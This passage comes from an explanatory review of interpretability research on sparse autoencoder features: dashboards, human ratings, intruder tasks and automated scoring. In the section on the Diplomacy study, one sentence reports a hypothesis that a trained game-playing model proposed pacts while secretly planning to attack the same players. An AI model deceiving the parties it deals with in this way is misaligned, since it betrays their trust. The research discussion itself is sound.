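The gap in feature 6510 is much harder to see. Its excerpts would all support "starts with S", and the only clue would be an unshaded "short" in one of them. If a word occurs once in 10,000 tokens, twenty excerpts have about a 23% chance of containing it if each is 128 tokens long, and about a 4% chance if each is 21 tokens long. Even if the word appeared, the visitor would have to notice the missing shading. If absorption is only partial, the feature still activates weakly on the word, but those activations will never be among the top excerpts.

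Neuronpedia pages also list the features with the most similar directions, which could lead a visitor to the feature that took over. But feature 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, so it could easily rank too low to be listed.

### What a feature does when it is active

Feature 1085 also shows that a feature can do more than its excerpts suggest. A visitor to its page would see the word "short" and correctly conclude that the feature detects it, but would find no sign that the model also relies on the feature for the word's first letter.

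The top excerpts reflect a feature's encoder. The feature's effect depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use it, so it may not match the excerpts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the idea of war when it is active. Together, what activates the feature and what it promotes suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

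Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions capture a feature's effect on the model's output. They turned a feature up while the model wrote text, and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model then read a description of the first feature and had to pick which of the three sets of texts that feature had produced, so chance was 33.3%. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream (the main pathway between its layers), it picked correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on top excerpts. It scored 56.5% with descriptions based on the promoted and suppressed tokens, the same kind of lists that dashboards show, and 54.9% with descriptions based on the tokens whose scores changed most when the feature was turned up. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.32.

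None of these is high, so the token lists are only a somewhat better guide to the effect than the excerpts, but the excerpts were generally better for predicting which text activates a feature. For Gemma 2, combining the sources improved both kinds of prediction by 6 to 10 points over the best single method, which is a good reason to read the whole page.

The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, one from the excerpts and one from the token lists. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23% the token lists gave a broader version of the same idea, in another 23% the descriptions covered different but compatible aspects, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed tests of both activation and effect, so descriptions of features in general may match less often.

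Token lists can even help with features that have no excerpts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia recorded as never active and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker and a single token, which is unlike normal writing, but a lack of excerpts is still weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

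Huang and colleagues tested the effect of neurons more directly by giving GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replacing some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about another year. If the neurons represent the year, the answer should change to match. On most tasks, neurons with relevant descriptions changed the answer no more than random neurons did. But neurons that the researchers chose by measuring their activation on relevant and irrelevant words had much larger effects. A neuron's activations can therefore be a good guide to what it does if one measures them across many cases instead of relying on a description of the top excerpts.

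In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) started from the model's weights, without using excerpts. They looked for features whose ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and whose effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass.

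There is stronger evidence that these features do what their token lists suggest. Removing one changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while removing a comparable feature that had failed the test changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13.

Other features affect which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws information from. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should have a strong effect of this kind. Removing one of them usually changed the attention pattern many times more than removing a comparable feature did. Such a feature might have clear excerpts, but its main effect would be to make the model attend to a certain earlier word.

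A dashboard's list of promoted tokens can show some of what the excerpts leave out. If the tokens are all forms of one word, they are probably a good guide to the feature's direct effect on the model's output, and a mismatch with the excerpts is worth taking seriously. If the tokens look unrelated, the feature may affect where the model attends, act through later layers or do very little, and the dashboard doesn't show which.

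## How have people rated text features, and what do the ratings show?

People who rate top-activating text find sparse features much easier to interpret than neurons, and they rate different kinds of sparse features about equally. Their ratings measure how coherent the excerpts look to someone who already knows the field. The main studies did not test whether the raters were right about what the features respond to.

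### Six studies from 2022 to 2024

Most of the evidence comes from six studies that are now at least two years old. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary neurons to neurons from "SoLU" models, whose modified activation function is meant to give each neuron a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared neurons to sparse features, as did *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

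The other three studies compared one kind of feature with another. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind design that determines separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same company, compared this design with two others, TopK and JumpReLU. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) compared autoencoders with transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations.

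In five of the studies, raters did not know which kind of unit they were looking at. Marks and colleagues do not mention blinding. In the table, margins marked "roughly" are 95% margins calculated from the number of units.

| Study | Raters | Units | On screen | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Some of the authors | 660 neurons | About 20 snippets with strong activations | Interpretable or not | About 60% for SoLU and 35% for ordinary neurons in models of up to 40 layers (gap of 25 points, roughly ±9) |
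| Bricken and colleagues | One author | 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons | Excerpts from the whole activation range, promoted tokens | 0 to 14 | Median 12 for features, 0 for neurons |
| Marks and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Random features and neurons, plus the top 30 of each for two tasks | Excerpts, top tokens, tokens affected by removing the unit | 0 to 100 | Mean 52.8 for random features, 32.6 for random neurons, no margin given |
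| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | Five for one model, seven for another | 342 features | A standard feature dashboard | No, maybe, yes (0 to 2) | Gated features 0.13 higher (90% interval 0 to 0.26) |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | The authors | 100 features | Top-activating examples | Interpretable, maybe, not | 41 of 50 for transcoders, 38 of 50 for autoencoders (gap of 6 points, roughly ±16) |
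| *Jumping Ahead* | Five | 405 features from 81 autoencoders | Summary statistics, excerpts from the whole activation range | No, maybe, yes | Similar for all three designs (roughly ±12 points on any gap) |

Sparse features scored much higher than neurons in both studies that compared them. Bricken and colleagues considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median neuron scored 0, which means that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median for features leaves out 460 of the autoencoder's 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active, but including the rarely active ones would probably not have changed the median much.

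Differences between kinds of features are much harder to detect. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used a good design for this, in which each rater judged gated and ordinary features from the same places in the same model, so a strict rater was equally strict about both. With 171 pairs, the advantage of gated features was not quite significant (p = 0.060), and the researchers concluded only that gated features were "at least comparable". A study of this size would give little help in choosing between two good autoencoders.

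The ratings also come mostly from small models. Bricken and colleagues used a model with one layer, and Marks and colleagues used one with 70 million parameters. In the largest model that Elhage and colleagues tested, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the advantage of SoLU neurons shrank to 42% against 33%. With 60 neurons of each kind, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which people can't work out in a minute or two.

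### What it takes to get a high rating

In the SoLU study, raters marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They had one to two minutes to look at about 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long. At 240 words a minute, a person can read at most 480 words in that time, or 24 words per snippet. The raters must have looked mainly at the highlighted tokens and the words beside them, so they would usually have missed a cause further back in the text.

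Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the raters also saw few cases in which a neuron stayed off despite the supposed pattern.

Bricken and colleagues used a more careful procedure. They divided each unit's activations into eleven equal ranges from zero to the maximum and took excerpts from all of them, so that a unit could not score well on its strongest examples alone. The annotator formed an interpretation from the excerpts and the promoted tokens, then gave up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted, and 3 for how specific it was. (An extra point was available if the promoted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects, but nobody could earn it along with full marks for promoted tokens, so the maximum was 14.)

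A wrong interpretation can score well on this scale. For example, an annotator might decide that the imaginary bracket feature, which depends on an earlier "placebo", responds to closing brackets in medical research. The annotator could be fully confident, find that every activating token fits, and call the interpretation highly specific, which would earn it 11 points before counting the promoted tokens. The annotator would be unlikely to discover the mistake, because they would be judging the interpretation against the same kind of evidence that suggested it.

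In a set of case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues used the model's weights and activations to work out what a feature responded to before they looked at any text. One feature in GPT-2 Small seemed to receive its input from semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the top excerpts, these did include semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This match is stronger evidence than a high rating because the guess could have turned out wrong, but the method takes far more work than reading a dashboard.

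Features rated interpretable can also be very different from one another. Of the features that Dunefsky and colleagues found interpretable, 16 of the 38 from the autoencoder seemed to be active on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 from the transcoder. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the overall ratings were nearly the same. The transcoder had 35 interpretable features that seemed to depend on context, and the autoencoder had 22. The distinction matters because single-token features also turn up in random networks.

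Raters may also favor topics over grammar. Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators often described features by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This may have affected the ratings of features that mattered for particular tasks. Features important for predicting professions from biographies averaged 81.5, and many of them detected gendered names and pronouns. Features important for matching verbs to their subjects averaged 62.3. The verb-matching features may be less coherent, or their grammatical patterns may just be harder to notice.

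Annotators in the BERT study found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, but none of the six later studies mixed excerpts from random directions into the set that people rated. Bricken and colleagues came closest by training an autoencoder on a model with shuffled weights. They found many features for single tokens. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or mathematical text, and they couldn't make much sense of these features. This is encouraging, but they knew which model they were looking at and did not score the features on the rubric.

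### Why a blinded comparison can still be useful

A blinded comparison can rank two methods correctly even if the raters say yes too easily. Suppose that a share $q$ of units have a real pattern, which raters always recognise, and that raters also say yes to a share $g$ of the other units. The share of yes answers then follows the formula for guessing in a forced choice, with $g$ as the chance level:

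$$p = q + (1-q)g$$

If $g$ is the same for methods A and B, then

$$p_A - p_B = (1-g)(q_A - q_B)$$

So easy yeses shrink the gap between the methods but can't reverse it.

Mistaken yeses distort the absolute numbers much more than the comparison between SoLU and ordinary neurons. If raters in the SoLU study never said yes by mistake, then 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones had a real pattern. If they said yes to a third of the neurons without one, the true shares would be about 40% and 3%. SoLU comes out ahead either way, but the share of ordinary neurons that people can interpret falls from about a third to almost none. Individual annotators in the BERT study found a pattern in random sentences roughly a third of the time, but that rate is probably too high for the SoLU study, where the raters had a stricter rule.

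The argument depends on $g$ being the same for both methods. A method could make the top excerpts look cleaner without giving the unit a clearer meaning, and raters would then say yes more often. Blinding doesn't prevent this because the bias is in the excerpts.

SoLU itself may be an example. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of the layer's total activity, calculated with a function called softmax that gives most of the total to the largest values:

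$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Four neurons with values 4, 1, 4 and 1 end up at about 2, 0, 2 and 0. Nearly eliminating the weak values should make the strongest excerpts more consistent. But the models also rescaled the whole layer afterwards, so later layers could still use information in the small values. The raters saw the activations from before this rescaling.

Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that SoLU hides features in this way, and they later added a note that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". Further experiments had weakened their hope that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, particularly in models designed to have clean strong activations.

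The higher ratings for sparse features are probably more reliable, because Bricken and colleagues' annotator saw examples from the whole activation range. Even so, stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

### Who the raters were

Authors rated units they had built themselves in three of the six studies. The two Google DeepMind papers give the number of raters but do not identify them. Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

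Researchers in the field know what features tend to look like, so they will recognise some patterns that a newcomer would miss. They may also be readier to accept a pattern, since the method is supposed to produce them. Blinding keeps this readiness from biasing a comparison between two methods, but not from raising the ratings overall. Marks and colleagues expect ratings from a random sample of people to vary more.

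Colleagues can have different standards. In the SoLU study, one annotator marked about 20% of ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons. When they compared notes, they found that the first annotator was stricter and less willing to ignore weak activations.

Raters agreed more closely in the study *From Input to Output* (2026), where two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders separately rated how plausible an interpretation was for each of 40 features. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40. An automatic system had already written the interpretations, which probably made it easier to agree than if each rater had started from the excerpts. Both raters could also find the same mistaken interpretation very plausible, such as "closing brackets in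 medical research".

Researchers can find raters outside their own team without much difficulty. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers recruited 16 people "to reduce potential author bias" and had them rate features of image networks as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Each person worked for about two hours at minimum wage. A similar panel for text features would show how much the existing ratings depend on expertise, though some features would need raters who can read program code or several languages.

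### Trying out a whole tool

Researchers have also studied whether complete dashboards and similar tools help people with tasks such as finding a feature for a given concept. These studies could measure whether people end up with correct beliefs about the features, but so far they have mostly measured whether people liked the tool.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested SAEfarer, a tool for investigating why a text classifier gets things right or wrong. It shows a feature's top excerpts next to the classifier's predictions on the texts that activate the feature. Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders learned to use the tool, then spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics. They then completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.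 Their scores averaged 79, which counts as "good".

The interviews are more informative than the score. Participants wanted to see whole articles because the snippets often didn't include enough text to explain the activation. Without that context, a snippet copied into the tool's test box might not activate the feature as it had in the original article. Some features were hard to reproduce with any test case. One participant thought the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to check whether they have understood a feature.

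SAEfarer lets users look below the top excerpts. One feature's strongest examples are all about the Space Shuttle, while its weaker ones include other spacecraft and the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. A user who looked at the weaker examples would see this immediately, but the study did not measure how often participants did so or whether they changed their minds.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds features whose labels are similar to a concept the user types in. Users can then read the features' excerpts, test them on their own sentences and strengthen the features while the model writes. Twelve computer-science students, all with some knowledge of sparse autoencoders, had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice.

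The students' average answers to the ten questions about the tool were all between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. That shows they liked it, but paid volunteers who have just had a demonstration tend to be polite, and the students had no other tool to compare it with. Li and colleagues do not report how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions, or whether they chose the same one, although the task could easily have produced a measure of accuracy.

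One of their demonstrations suggests how such a tool could correct a mistaken belief. The tool plots each excerpt's activation against its similarity to the feature's label. An expert examining a feature labelled as references to plants noticed an excerpt with high activation but low similarity, in which "plant" meant a factory. The expert concluded that the feature responded mainly to the word itself, then tested other sentences, and the results fitted this idea. An ordinary dashboard might well have included the same excerpt without drawing attention to it.

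### Do ratings predict usefulness?

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a user study that relied less on opinion than ratings do, because participants' answers could be wrong. Participants read a feature's description and wrote phrases that matched it, along with counterfactual phrases. The study compared descriptions in ordinary English with descriptions in a structured pattern language, and the researchers chose only features with accurate descriptions of both kinds. It therefore tested whether people understand an accurate description, not whether they could work one out from the excerpts.

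Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with usefulness more directly in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, and generated hypotheses about how its behaviour had changed during training. Some hypotheses came from single sparse features, some from groups of related features, and some from a language model that had read summaries of the games. Three experts rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each hypothesis, whether they could easily apply it to new examples and whether they would want to explore it further.

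The experts rated the hypotheses from the summaries and from groups of features highly, and those from single features lower. Yan and colleagues then gave three language models pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. A hypothesis counted as useful if the models did significantly better after reading it. By that standard, 26 of the 29 hypotheses from groups of features were useful, as were 9 of the 20 from single features. Only 3 of the 14 from the summaries were useful, despite their high ratings.

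In a second user study with human judges, Yan and colleagues concluded that even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be "worse than useless" to people, although some hypotheses from sparse features helped.

A feature's description can be accurate even if the feature is a poor guide to training, so these results don't measure how well people read excerpts. The test with language models was also a bit unfair to the summaries, because each passage was only 250 tokens long. One hypothesis was that the model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players, which would be hard to spot in so little text. But the experts had been asked whether they could apply each hypothesis to new examples, and their answers poorly predicted which hypotheses would help anyone do so.

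## Can people tell activating from non-activating text?

People usually can, as long as the non-activating text is about something else. In the closest text counterpart to the image experiments, readers saw five short excerpts and tried to pick the one that did not activate a feature. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Because this task has right and wrong answers, it provides much better evidence than a rating. But the readers were the researchers, and the highlighting may have revealed some answers.

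### Odd words out

Researchers first used intruder tasks on lists of words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could make sense of topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of documents into topics, groups of words that tend to occur together. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", for example, most people quickly pick "apple". Eight online workers judged each set. Guessing among the six words would find the intruder about 17% of the time.

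The workers generally did worst on topics from the model that was best at predicting new documents. A component can apparently help a model predict text without making much sense to people.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. One topic's most probable words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder.

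Chang and colleagues made the task easier by removing names, because early versions required too much general knowledge, and by telling workers to judge words by meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. A test of language-model features can't be simplified in these ways, because many features respond to names, grammar or spelling.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) applied the task to a sparse autoencoder. The researchers started from GloVe and word2vec, two standard sets of word vectors that represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. They trained the autoencoder to turn each list into 1,000 numbers, most of them close to zero. Workers saw the four words with the highest values in one position of the list, plus an intruder. The researchers also tested the original vectors and the method from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) for comparison.

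| Word vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 26% |
| Earlier sparse method | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

Chance was 20%, so people scored close to chance with the original vectors and well above it with SPINE's. The percentages are for the majority answer of three workers, so they are higher than a single reader's score would be. If each worker were independently right 60% of the time, and wrong answers were spread evenly, the majority would be right 72% of the time.

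On the original GloVe vectors, at least two of the three workers gave the same answer to 76% of the questions, compared with the 52% expected from independent guessing. But the majority answer was right only 23% of the time. The workers must have shared some idea of which word looked odd that had almost nothing to do with the vectors. Agreement between readers is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a unit.

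### Five excerpts and one intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, replaced the words with passages of text. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, even if nobody can describe the difference. This avoids a problem with automatic labels, where a low score may mean only that the label is bad.

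They used features from four autoencoders trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, of which 32 could be active on any one token.

Readers saw five excerpts of 32 tokens each, about half a minute of reading. Four excerpts activated the feature, with the active tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, did not activate it and came from a pool of passages that activated other features. Almost any passage activates some features, so the intruder was probably not much different from random text. An unhighlighted intruder would have been obvious, so the program highlighted randomly chosen tokens in it, as many as the activating excerpts had on average, rounded down.

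All four activating excerpts came from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. The top tenth includes far more activations than the top panel of a dashboard. Feature 5621, for example, is active 13,000 times in a sample, so its top tenth has 1,300 activations, and a dashboard might show twenty of them.

Average accuracy was 64% over 105 features. It was 78% on the most strongly activating tenths and up to 20% lower on the weakest, though still well above chance. Accuracy also varied widely between features, with a third scoring above 80% and one in seven below 30%. The best-scoring group of features stayed above 75% even on weak activations, while the other groups declined more steeply.

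The scores for individual features are rough because readers typically judged only 10 to 20 sets per feature. With 15 sets, a feature's score can easily be off by 12 percentage points by chance. A reader who guessed every time would still score above 30% on about one feature in six, so the share of unreadable features could be a bit higher than one in seven. The overall average is more reliable, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

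An earlier version with the same title (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported 65% over 56 features. The other three results (78% on the strongest activations, a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%) are the same in both versions. Either they barely changed when the number of features nearly doubled, or the researchers didn't update them.

The participants were the two researchers. One of them ran most of the experiments, so the 64% may largely reflect one expert's reading. They didn't know which tenth the excerpts came from, and they shuffled the features to make it harder to carry knowledge from one set to the next. Still, someone who sees the same feature fifteen times probably learns something about it.

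To check whether the results depended on the reader, both researchers judged 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87. That is high agreement for only three to five sets per feature. But both had helped develop the test and had seen many features before. The image experiments found no significant difference between experts and novices, but nobody has made that comparison for this task.

### A weak activation among strong ones

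When all four activating excerpts come from the same tenth, the test misses features that respond to different things at different activation levels. A feature that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to car wheels would get a perfect score at both levels, because four excerpts about wheels are as easy to distinguish from random text as four about dogs.

The good scores on weak activations therefore don't show that a dashboard's top excerpts would help a reader recognise weak ones. The harder image test measured this directly by using extreme references and less extreme queries, but nobody has run the same test with human readers of text features.

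Paulo and Belrose came closest in a variant of their task where all five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the feature's activations than the other four. They ran this variant on 3,700 features with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the reader.

They reasoned that if a feature has one meaning and is simply on or off, the strength of its activation carries no information, so accuracy should be close to 20% for every combination. If a feature instead measures the degree of something, such as how angry a passage is, distant tenths should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter which of the two supplies the intruder.

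The results matched neither prediction. Llama identified the intruder 51% of the time when the other four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder came from the weakest. When the four excerpts came from a weak tenth, it almost never did better than chance. With a strongly activating intruder among those weak excerpts, it was right only about 13% of the time, so it was more likely to choose any given weak excerpt than the strong one.

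One explanation is that strongly activating excerpts resemble each other, while weakly activating ones differ from them in many different ways. We can represent the strong excerpts as points close together at the centre of a space, and the weak ones as points at distance $r$ from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other. The squared distance is then about 0 between two strong excerpts, $r^2$ between a strong and a weak one, and $2r^2$ between two weak ones. We also assume that the reader picks the excerpt with the largest average squared distance from the other four.

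| Set of five | Average for a strong excerpt | Average for a weak excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Four strong, one weak | $r^2/4$ | $r^2$ |
| Four weak, one strong | $r^2$ | $7r^2/4$ |

In both cases a weak excerpt looks like the odd one out, so the reader is right only when the intruder is the weak excerpt. With some random error, accuracy would be well above chance when the intruder is weak and below chance when it is strong, as it was for Llama.

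The asymmetry also suggests that the typical feature is unlike the example of dogs and wheels. If weak activations had a clear theme of their own, a dog among four wheels would stand out, and accuracy would be above chance. Weak activations seem to be a loose assortment, though not just noise, since people could still distinguish them from random text.

If that is right, a dashboard's top excerpts make a feature look more consistent than it is, but they usually don't leave out a second, equally consistent meaning. This is an average over thousands of features, so some could still have one. It also depends on the judgement of one language model, Llama, and people might notice differences that it missed.

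Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't both have a single meaning and be simply on or off. That seems right, but a typical feature could still have either several meanings or one meaning with unclear boundaries.

### Is 64% worse than 92%?

Readers chose correctly 64% of the time with text, and people in the first laboratory experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs. The gap looks large, but guessing gives 20% in one task and 50% in the other. The standard correction, $(p-c)/(1-c)$, gives

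$$\frac{0.64-0.20}{0.80} = 0.55, \qquad \frac{0.78-0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.73, \qquad \frac{0.92-0.50}{0.50} = 0.84$$

for text at all levels, text with strong activations and photographs. Photographs still come out ahead, by less.

Even these corrected scores aren't comparable, because the correction assumes that a participant either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Suppose instead that every option gives the participant an impression of how likely it is to be the right answer, with some random error. On average, the right answer makes a stronger impression than the others by $d$, measured in standard deviations of the error. The participant picks the option with the strongest impression. With $m$ options, the chance of being right is

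$$P_m(d) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z-d)\,\Phi(z)^{m-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of it below $z$. In words, the right answer makes an impression of strength $z$, and each of the other $m-1$ options has to fall below it.

With $d = 2$, the formula gives 92% for two options and 79% for five. The same ability therefore produces a corrected score of 0.84 with two options and about 0.73 with five, because more wrong options can look right by accident. The table uses this model to convert the text results to a two-way choice.

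| Result | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Equivalent two-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all activation levels | 64% | 0.55 | about 85% |
| Text, strongest activations | 78% | 0.73 | about 92% |
| Photographs, laboratory | 92% | 0.84 | 92% |

So the number of options could explain the whole gap in accuracy between strong text activations and photographs, and the accuracies don't show that people read text worse than images. The conversion is too crude to show that people read both equally well, partly because features differed so much from one another.

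The tasks also differ in ways that a formula can't correct for. People in the image experiment had eighteen reference photographs, but the reader in the text task wasn't told which excerpts activated the feature and had to work out the theme from five excerpts, one of which was misleading. Accuracy on images was only 73% when people had a single strongly activating photograph as a reference, so having few examples probably made the text task harder.

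Other differences probably made the text task easier. The text had highlighting, while the photographs had nothing to show which part mattered. The people who read the text were also experts in the method.

It isn't clear whether people could rule out a weakly activating photograph more easily than an intruder excerpt.

"Weak" also means different things in the two tasks. With 32 of 32,000 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about 0.1% of tokens, so even its weakest activations are in the top 0.1% of all tokens. The less extreme photographs were at or below the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. A small drop in accuracy from strong to weak text activations therefore isn't evidence that text features stay easier to recognize than image units as activations weaken.

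A fair comparison would need the same task for images and text. Paulo and Belrose built a text version of the two-way choice, with reference and query examples, but they used it to test a small embedding model, not people.

### Clues in the highlighting

A reader might notice that the intruder's highlighting is random without understanding the feature at all.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how serious this can be. They ran an intruder task on a model that predicts protein structure, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reader. Each example was a stretch of 33 amino acids, centred on the point where the feature was most active. When they highlighted random positions in the intruder, a rule that picked the example whose centre was not highlighted found the intruder 80.4% of the time, without looking at the amino acids.

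Copying the highlighting from another real example of the same feature onto the intruder fixed the problem. A rule that used only the highlighted positions then scored 20.4%, almost exactly chance.

Paulo and Belrose matched the number of highlighted tokens but not their positions. They don't say whether they centred their excerpts on the peak token, so the 80.4% may not apply to their task. Whether the highlighted tokens are next to each other is a second clue, and it doesn't depend on centring. They note that many features are active on more than one token in an excerpt, sometimes on several in a row. Two tokens chosen at random from 32 are neighbours only about 6% of the time, and three are all in a row only 0.6% of the time. If four excerpts each have a highlighted phrase and the fifth has three scattered words, a reader can pick out the fifth at a glance.

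These clues can't explain all of the results. If the highlighting had revealed most answers for every feature, hardly any feature would have scored below 30%, but one in seven did. The clues would also have been much weaker for features active on one token at a time, unless the excerpts were centred. They probably raised some features' scores a lot and others' hardly at all.

The study has no condition that measures this effect. In the image experiments, testing people without reference images showed how much they could guess from the queries alone. An intruder task has no separate references to remove, but one could build sets with four excerpts from four different features, each with its real highlighting, and a fifth with random highlighting. The excerpts would share no theme, so any success above chance (20%) would have to come from the highlighting or something else unrelated to meaning.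 If readers scored 40% on such sets, the corrected score for the main result would fall from 0.55 to $(0.64-0.40)/(1-0.40)$, or 0.40.

### Right answers with the wrong theme

Even if the highlighting gave no clue, a reader could find the intruder without knowing what activates the feature. They would only need to notice a property that the four activating excerpts share and the intruder lacks. For example, someone who thought that the imaginary "placebo" feature responded to any closing bracket would easily pick out a recipe with "of" highlighted.

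The top sentences for random directions in BERT would probably pass the intruder test too, since annotators found patterns in most of them. A high score shows that the excerpts share a property the intruder lacks, but not that the feature responds to that property.

Which excerpt looks odd can also depend on the theme the reader has in mind. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of "apple, orange, android". The intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. More examples would settle the theme, but four excerpts may fit several. A reader who picks the wrong theme may choose the wrong excerpt even though the feature has a clear meaning, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless either.

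The task also can't reveal text that a feature misses. The "starts with S" feature that stays off on "short" would do very well, because "short" is never highlighted in the four activating excerpts and will seldom appear in a random intruder. *From superposition to sparse codes* similarly describes word intrusion as a test of specificity, not sensitivity. Jedryszek and Crook also note that their task doesn't check whether a feature stays off on other amino acids of the same type.

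Their results also show how much can depend on the choice of intruder. Many of their features seemed to respond to a particular amino acid, much as many text features respond to a particular word. Claude found the intruder 34.3% of the time, and a rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids did slightly better, at 36.3%. In 150 sets, the most common highlighted amino acid happened to be the same in the intruder as in the real examples. Claude was right on only 15.3% of those, compared with 34.6% on the other sets for the same features. On the matched sets it did no better than guessing, so there was no sign that it used the surrounding context. (The instructions told it to start from the highlighted amino acids, which probably made this worse.)

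People might do better with text, since they know far more about English than about proteins. But the random highlighting in Paulo and Belrose's task allows the same shortcut. If the highlighted words are "stop", "stop", "stop", "stop" and "table", readers can pick out the intruder without reading the rest. A test of whether they understand the context would need an intruder in which "stop" is highlighted but the feature is inactive, and nobody has yet given human readers such a test.

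## Can a language model replace the human reader?

A language model can largely replace people for ranking features by how easy they are to read. In the intruder task, scores from a good model correlated at 0.83 with scores from human readers. The model's scores are a weaker guide to how accurate people would be, and they don't show which mistakes people make. In some tests, a simple rule that ignores the feature's meaning can score higher than a language model.

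### An image-similarity score in place of a participant

The human study of nine image networks cost at least $12,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed a much cheaper substitute, the machine interpretability score. The score replaces the participant in the forced choice between two photographs.

The score depends only on how similar the photographs look. DreamSim, a program whose makers tuned it to match human judgements of similarity, compares each query photograph with each reference. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query $q$ and a set of references $E$. A plus sign marks strongly activating photographs and a minus sign weakly activating ones. The method then computes

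$$D = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big]$$

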